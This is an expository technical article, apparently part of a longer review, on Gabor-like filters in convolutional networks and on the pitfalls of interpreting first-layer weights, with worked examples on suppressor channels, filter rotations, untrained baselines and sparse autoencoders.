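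The Gabor network's advantage in the other results also looks like a head start. On Dogs vs Cats, the ordinary network was about six points behind on its training images too, so it was learning more slowly rather than overfitting. On ImageNet, the Gabor network led by 2.3 points after 25 passes through the data, then lost its lead. The Gabor network also took 1.2 to 2 times as long to complete each pass.

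The Gabor networks started with Gabor filters and stayed restricted to Gabor functions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. An ordinary layer that started with the same Gabor filters would be a fairer baseline. Riad and colleagues included such a baseline when they tested speech detection, and most of the gain there came from the restriction.

A restricted layer may also need fewer filters. In *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, Imamura and Arizumi (2021) worked with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Its first layer has 64 colour filters of 3×3 pixels, which they count as 192 single-channel kernels. They enlarged the kernels to 7×7, trained the network and replaced each kernel with the closest Gabor function from a grid of parameter values. They then trained it again, adjusting only the Gabor parameters in the first layer. Finally, they removed the weakest kernels for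 as long as accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points, which left 29.4 kernels on average.

Comparing the Gabor layer with all 192 kernels exaggerates the benefit, because an ordinary layer also has unnecessary kernels. With ordinary retraining, the same pruning removed 55% of the kernels and left about 86, which is a fairer baseline. The Gabor layer still needed only about a third as many. The exact saving is uncertain, because a count of 29.4 implies that 85% of the kernels were unnecessary, while a table in the same paper gives 91%, or about 17 left. For ResNet-20, a smaller network, pruning removed 75% of the Gabor kernels and 21% of the ordinary ones.

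Before pruning, the Gabor version of VGG-16 was 93.1% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the version with ordinary 7×7 filters and 93.4% for the original with 3×3 filters. Imamura and Arizumi don't report the accuracy after fitting but before retraining, which would have tested the fit directly.

Using fewer kernels also doesn't reduce the number of weights in the first layer much, because each kernel is larger. The 29.4 Gabor kernels have about 1,440 weights in total, against 1,728 for the original 192. The saving is larger in the second layer, which needs only about a fifth as many weights because pruning whole colour filters left an average of 13.2 instead of 64.

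The low count may be partly due to how weight decay acts on a Gabor function. Weight decay can remove a Gabor kernel by shrinking one number, the amplitude, which scales the whole kernel. To remove an ordinary 7×7 kernel, it has to shrink all 49 weights. Imamura and Arizumi saw many Gabor kernels vanish during retraining, while ordinary kernels that started from the same fits changed little. The number of surviving kernels therefore depends on how the layer is parameterised as well as on how many patterns the network needs.

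### Fixed filters and unfamiliar images

Some networks use Gabor filters that stay fixed during training. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses them to reduce the energy and time that training takes. More recent work examines whether they help a network handle images unlike those it was trained on.

In *Prewired static visual receptive fields for environment-agnostic perception*, Kang, Baek and Paik (2026) put a fixed Gabor bank in the first layer of AlexNet and trained the other layers. Their images came from PACS, a dataset with seven kinds of object, each shown in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. According to a commentary by Freeman (2026), *Making neural networks more neural*, such a network could recognise sketches well after training only on photographs, while conventional networks did poorly when the style changed.

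Kang and colleagues compared fixed Gabor filters with two controls. Other types of filter did less well, which suggests that the Gabor shape mattered. Gabor filters that training could adjust also did less well, so keeping them fixed seems to have helped too. Training may have tuned the adjustable filters to details of the photographs that sketches lack. A substitution test that used only photographs would not reveal this, because a filter can suit the training images and still work poorly on others.

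They attribute this to the fixed bank giving the network less opportunity to overfit. About six principal components accounted for most of the variation in the fixed-bank network's first-layer activity, compared with about nine in a conventional network. But colour could explain part of both results. Freeman describes the filters as varying in orientation, frequency and envelope, so the bank may have ignored colour, which is of little use for recognising sketches. Training a conventional network on grey images would test this.

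Kang and colleagues also found that the Gabor network relied more on shape and less on texture. It lost less accuracy than the conventional network when they emphasised the edges in the images, but more when they cut the images up and shuffled the pieces. Freeman considers the shuffling a weak test of texture and suggests using real textures such as bark, fur and cloth.

Claims about adversarial attacks need a different control. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that networks with trainable Gabor filters in their early layers resist these attacks better than ordinary networks and are about as accurate. However, *First Line of Defense*, by Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, describes a first layer designed to filter out adversarial noise without Gabor functions. It uses more and larger filters, along with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest output in each small area.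 To credit the Gabor shape, a study therefore has to compare layers with the same filter size, number of filters and pooling.

In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, Morita and Okuno (2026) photographed ten objects on a turntable from four distances. They trained each network on images from one distance and tested it on the other three. Some networks received the grey images directly, and others the outputs of fixed Gabor filters in four orientations. The table gives the average accuracy over the four training distances, with five runs for each.

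| Network | No Gabor filters | One phase | Two phases | Two phases with different wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 94.4% |

All three banks helped AlexNet, but the single-phase bank lowered ResNet18's accuracy by almost four points. ResNet18 improved with two wavelengths, though most of that gain came from the 47 cm training distance, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 91.4%. Accuracy fell slightly at the shortest distance. Morita and Okuno report no significant difference overall for ResNet18 or MobileNetV2.

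In this study, the Gabor filters came before the network's own first layer and didn't replace it. They gave the network an extra processing stage and several input channels instead of one. Even AlexNet's gain might come from the extra channels rather than from the Gabor shape, so a fixed bank of random filters with the same number of outputs would be a fairer baseline.

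## What a picture of the weights leaves out

To interpret the first-layer weights, someone who knew every one of them exactly would still need to know how pixels vary together in real images, whether later layers treat the filters as separate units, what untrained filters look like, and what the network does with the filters' outputs.

### Weights are not activation patterns

A large weight doesn't show that an input carries the signal a unit detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a brain signal s plus some interference d, such as a heartbeat. The second picks up only the interference:

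x₁ = s + d  and  x₂ = d.

If a filter receives two channels, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is uncorrelated interference, the weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Both weights have the same magnitude, although the second channel contains no signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls such an input a suppressor. It is useful because it cancels the interference. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, the first channel alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with the signal.

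The unit's *activation pattern* shows how the inputs vary, on average, with its output. For a filter **w** with output y, it is

**a** = Σₓ**w** / Var(y),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of **a** is the average change in one input when the output rises by 1. In the example, x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is 4, so Σₓ**w** = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output is s, which has variance 1, so the activation pattern is also (1, 0). It correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

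A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the output's correlation with the correct class from 0.83 to 0.92. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) points out that the direction of the weights depends mainly on the interference. If the interference in the two-channel example were half as strong in the second channel, the best weights would be (1, −2), so the plot would change even though the signal had not.

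Neighbouring pixels in photographs share most of their brightness, which interferes with a unit that detects contrast. The table converts four filters that act on two pixels. Each pixel has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9.

| Filter | Activation pattern |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.50, −0.50) |
| (1.1, −0.9) | (1.22, 0.38) |
| (1.94, −1.22) | (0.85, 0.53) |
| (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.90) |

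The first filter keeps its shape because it is a principal component of the pixels. The second looks almost the same as the first, but both pixels tend to be brighter when its output is high. The third is the ZCA filter from the whitening example, and its pattern is the smooth patch of brightness that whitening turns into a single point. The fourth has zero weight on the second pixel, but that pixel's brightness still rises and falls with the filter's output.

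The same thing happens in larger images. *EXACT* (2024) describes test images in which a classifier must tell a T shape from an L shape against smoothed noise. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so a background pixel can help cancel the noise in a pixel inside the shape. Many methods for explaining a network's decisions then mark the background pixel as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that the scores from several popular methods reduce to the weights for a linear model.

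Plotting activation patterns instead of filters wouldn't solve the problem. For the filter (1.1, −0.9), 84% of the output's variance comes from the difference between the pixels, so the unit mainly measures contrast even though its activation pattern resembles brightness. The weights are the right picture for predicting the output from a patch, and the activation pattern is right for predicting the average patch from the output.

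The two pictures match for every filter only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. White noise has both properties, so the averages that Ruslim and colleagues took over noise images approximate a unit's weights when the unit is nearly linear. The same averaging over photographs would give the activation pattern.

Kindermans and colleagues provide the best evidence that first-layer weights are less misleading than this suggests. For each unit in VGG-16, they estimated the part of the input that varies with the output, subtracted it, and tested how well linear regression could recover the output from what was left. A perfect estimate would leave nothing to recover. In the first layer, estimates that followed the direction of the weights removed some of the information, so the filters there are probably similar to their activation patterns. In higher layers, such estimates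 did little better than random directions.

The similarity in the first layer is only partial, because estimates based on activation patterns removed much more information throughout the network. Converting a filter to an activation pattern multiplies each of the filter's principal components by that component's variance. A filter confined to components of similar variance therefore keeps its shape, but even a small amount of a high-variance component can dominate the pattern. For example, if uniform brightness makes up 1% of a striped filter's squared weight and has 100 times the variance of the stripes, it would be about ten times as strong as the stripes in the activation pattern.

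A ReLU discards negative outputs, so the weights need to cancel interference only in patches that make the unit active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also calculated a separate pattern for those patches. This made little difference in all but one of the convolutional layers, so the simpler formula is probably adequate for first-layer filters.

### The next layer can mix the filters

If no nonlinear function comes between two layers, the second can undo any reversible mixing of the first layer's filters. Let the rows of a matrix W be the filters and let V hold the next layer's weights, so that the two layers together compute VW**x**. For any invertible matrix R,

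(VR⁻¹)(RW)**x** = VW**x**.

The filters RW may look completely different from W, but the network's output is the same. Here are two ways to compute the difference between two pixels:

```
filters                      next layer's weights
(1, 0.2)  and  (0.2, 1)      1.25  and  −1.25
(1, 1)    and  (1, −1)       0     and   1
```

A plot of the first pair would suggest that each unit responds to one pixel, while a plot of the second would suggest a brightness detector and an edge detector. The network's behaviour doesn't favour either description.

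Weight decay removes part of this freedom by penalising large weights. But rotating the filters among themselves does not change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay still allows it, just as fixing only the energy profile does.

A ReLU breaks the equivalence because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units give the outputs (−1, −1) for one patch and (−1, −2) for another. The ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both patches. Rotating the filters by 45° first changes the outputs to (0, −1.41) and (0.71, −2.12). The ReLU turns these into (0, 0) and (0.71, 0), so the next layer receives different inputs. Mixing the filters therefore changes what the layer can compute, unless it only reorders the units or rescales them by positive factors.

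This protection is incomplete. If a layer contains a filter with weighted sum s and its opposite with −s, the next layer can subtract one rectified output from the other:

ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s.

Many first-layer filters in AlexNet and InceptionV1 come in nearly opposite pairs. Subtracting one filter's ReLU output from the other's approximately restores the original weighted sum, which the second layer can combine with others. The second layer can therefore recover much of what the ReLU removes.

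The filters in a vision transformer's patch embedding can change much more without affecting the network's predictions. The network adds a position code to each embedded patch and normalises the resulting vector before passing it to further linear maps. The normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Any rotation that preserves the mean therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, as long as the later layers that read or add to the vector rotate to match. With 768 units, such a rotation has 767 × 766/2 = 293,761 free angles, and it could turn tidy Gabor filters into apparent static.

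Principal components avoid this problem. Rotating the filters gives

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW,

so the components that Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted stay the same. A PCA plot may resemble no individual filter, but it shows something that these rotations can't change.

Training may still favour particular units, however, because Adam scales the step for each weight separately and so doesn't treat all rotations alike. In MLP-Mixer, whose embedding units Tolstikhin and colleagues found to be Gabor-like at one patch size, the first mixing step applies a nonlinear function to each unit's values across the patches. There is therefore more reason to examine its units individually than those of a vision transformer. Fitting Gabor functions to a transformer's filters before and after a random rotation would show whether its individual units are special too.

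### Untrained filters as a baseline

A pattern in trained filters is evidence of learning only if untrained filters lack it. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared a random network with copies trained either by backpropagation or by one of three rules meant to be closer to learning in the brain. Each network had 32 first-layer filters of 3×3 pixels, and the copies were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images.

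The filters in every version, including the untrained one, showed patches of contrasting colour rather than oriented stripes. The study gives each filter a "Gabor-peakedness" score, the highest value in its Fourier transform divided by the average value. The mean was 1.99 ± 0.52 for backpropagation and 1.73 ± 0.45 for random filters, with the other rules between 1.73 and 1.82. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a filter trained by backpropagation would score higher than a random one only about 65% of the time. Yet the backpropagation network classified 75.0% of test images correctly, and the untrained one 10.0%, no better than guessing.

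The small gap in scores reflects the 3×3 filter size as much as the effect of training. Nine random weights score about 1.7 on average, while the VGG16 filter from earlier, an obvious diagonal edge, scores only 1.83. In an 11×11 filter, random weights score about 2.4, while a round Gabor function with a frequency of 0.2 and an envelope 2.5 pixels wide scores about 18. Leutenegger's result therefore shows that this score is a poor test for tiny filters, but not that training leaves larger ones looking random.

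Leutenegger also used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 photographs. This method measures how much the responses to each pair of photographs differ, in the network and in the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. In V1, the correlation was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the backpropagation network. Leutenegger originally concluded that early visual responses depend more on a network's architecture than on how it learns.

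Leutenegger's later work has overturned much of that conclusion. The networks had been trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the photographs in the comparison were 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that the gap disappeared when the photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels. Average brightness alone, a single number per photograph, scored 0.054, as high as the untrained network.

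In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), Leutenegger used regression to predict the activity at each point in V1 from the first layer's outputs. The trained network predicted it better than the untrained one in the original data and in a second dataset, where it did better for all eight people. It did better whether the outputs were averaged over the whole image or kept in an 8×8 grid.

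The untrained network's lead came mostly from a pattern of brain activity that was present for every photograph. When this shared pattern remains in the data, the similarity measure mainly reflects how strongly each photograph activates V1 as a whole. Subtracting each point's average over the scanning session cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leaving the second dataset unnormalised turned the untrained network's deficit of 0.012 into a lead of 0.116. One smaller lead in the original data remains unexplained, but it doesn't appear in the second dataset.

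Simple maps of brightness and local contrast are a useful baseline alongside an untrained network. In both datasets, they predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. With a 4×4 grid in the second dataset, the maps scored 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained network 0.342. A network can therefore beat its untrained copy without its filters explaining anything beyond brightness and contrast.

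Interest in random filters is much older than these studies. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, analysed a unit that applies one filter across a small region, squares the outputs and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the region's edges, the total is proportional to

Σ |F(ν)|² |X(ν)|²,

where F and X are the Fourier transforms of the filter and the input, and the sum runs over all frequencies ν. For an input of fixed length, the total is highest when all the input's energy is at the frequency where |F| peaks. The unit's favourite input is therefore a pure wave, in any phase, even if the filter looks like static. Saxe and colleagues also prove that a pure wave is nearly optimal without the wrap-around, provided the region is large.

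So a filter that looks random can belong to a unit tuned to stripes, though the tuning is usually weak. A random 11×11 filter's strongest response to a wave is nearly five times the average, compared with about 33 times for the round Gabor filter above. For a random 3×3 filter, it is only about twice the average.

Saxe and colleagues tested 11 architectures with filters from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels on grey CIFAR-10 images. The best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy, the best random one 53.2%, and a linear classifier on the raw pixels 28.2%. Training improved every architecture, but many trained networks did worse than random networks with better architectures. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the particular filters a network learned are important.

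### How later layers use the outputs

Even a clearly structured filter can serve different purposes in different networks. Some second-layer units in InceptionV1 add the rectified outputs of an edge filter and its opposite, so they respond whichever side of the edge is bright. A unit that subtracted one output from the other would distinguish the two kinds of edge, but the first-layer plot would be the same in both cases.

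Adding filters with different phases makes the response less sensitive to position. Take a striped pattern that has moved by δ degrees of its cycle, and ignore the fading of the filters towards their edges. An opposite pair gives a total of |cos δ|, which falls to zero after a quarter of a cycle. Adding a second pair, a quarter of a cycle out of phase with the first, gives

|cos δ| + |sin δ|,

which always stays between 1 and 1.41. A later unit that adds all four outputs therefore detects the stripes almost wherever they fall, although each filter is sensitive to position.

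InceptionV1's third layer then combines striped features into lines, corners and small curves. The filter pictures make the later weights readable, but the two have to be read together. For example, a list of a second-layer unit's inputs means little until one can see that two of them are opposite edges.

Looking at one unit at a time can also miss features that a layer represents with combinations of units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such combinations in the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's outputs from a few features at a time, each a fixed combination of units, much as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding rebuilds a patch from a few patterns. Gorton allowed twice as many features as units in the first layer and eight times as many in the fourth and fifth.

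One feature in the second layer responds fairly cleanly to gradual changes in brightness. Earlier researchers could not classify the unit that contributes most to it. That unit turned out to contribute to several features, including brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrasts and position-tolerant stripes.

Some units in the fifth layer were already known to detect curves, but none covered certain orientations. The autoencoder found features that fill several of these gaps. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton penalised active features more heavily, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This suggests the double curve was partly a product of the method's settings, so the features an autoencoder finds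 aren't necessarily the network's true units either.

Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't try to measure how common they are. The autoencoders for the fourth and fifth layers each covered only one branch, a group of units with the same filter size. In a later experiment on the whole fifth layer, many features were spread across branches, so the original search must have missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and calls for automated methods to survey the entire network.

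The evidence for the first layer is thin. Gorton shows one interpretable feature from it, and the clearest omissions are in the second and fifth layers. First-layer units may be easier to understand individually because many are simple edge and colour filters. One could test this by comparing how well single units and autoencoder features explain the first layer's outputs when both are limited to the same number of active elements.
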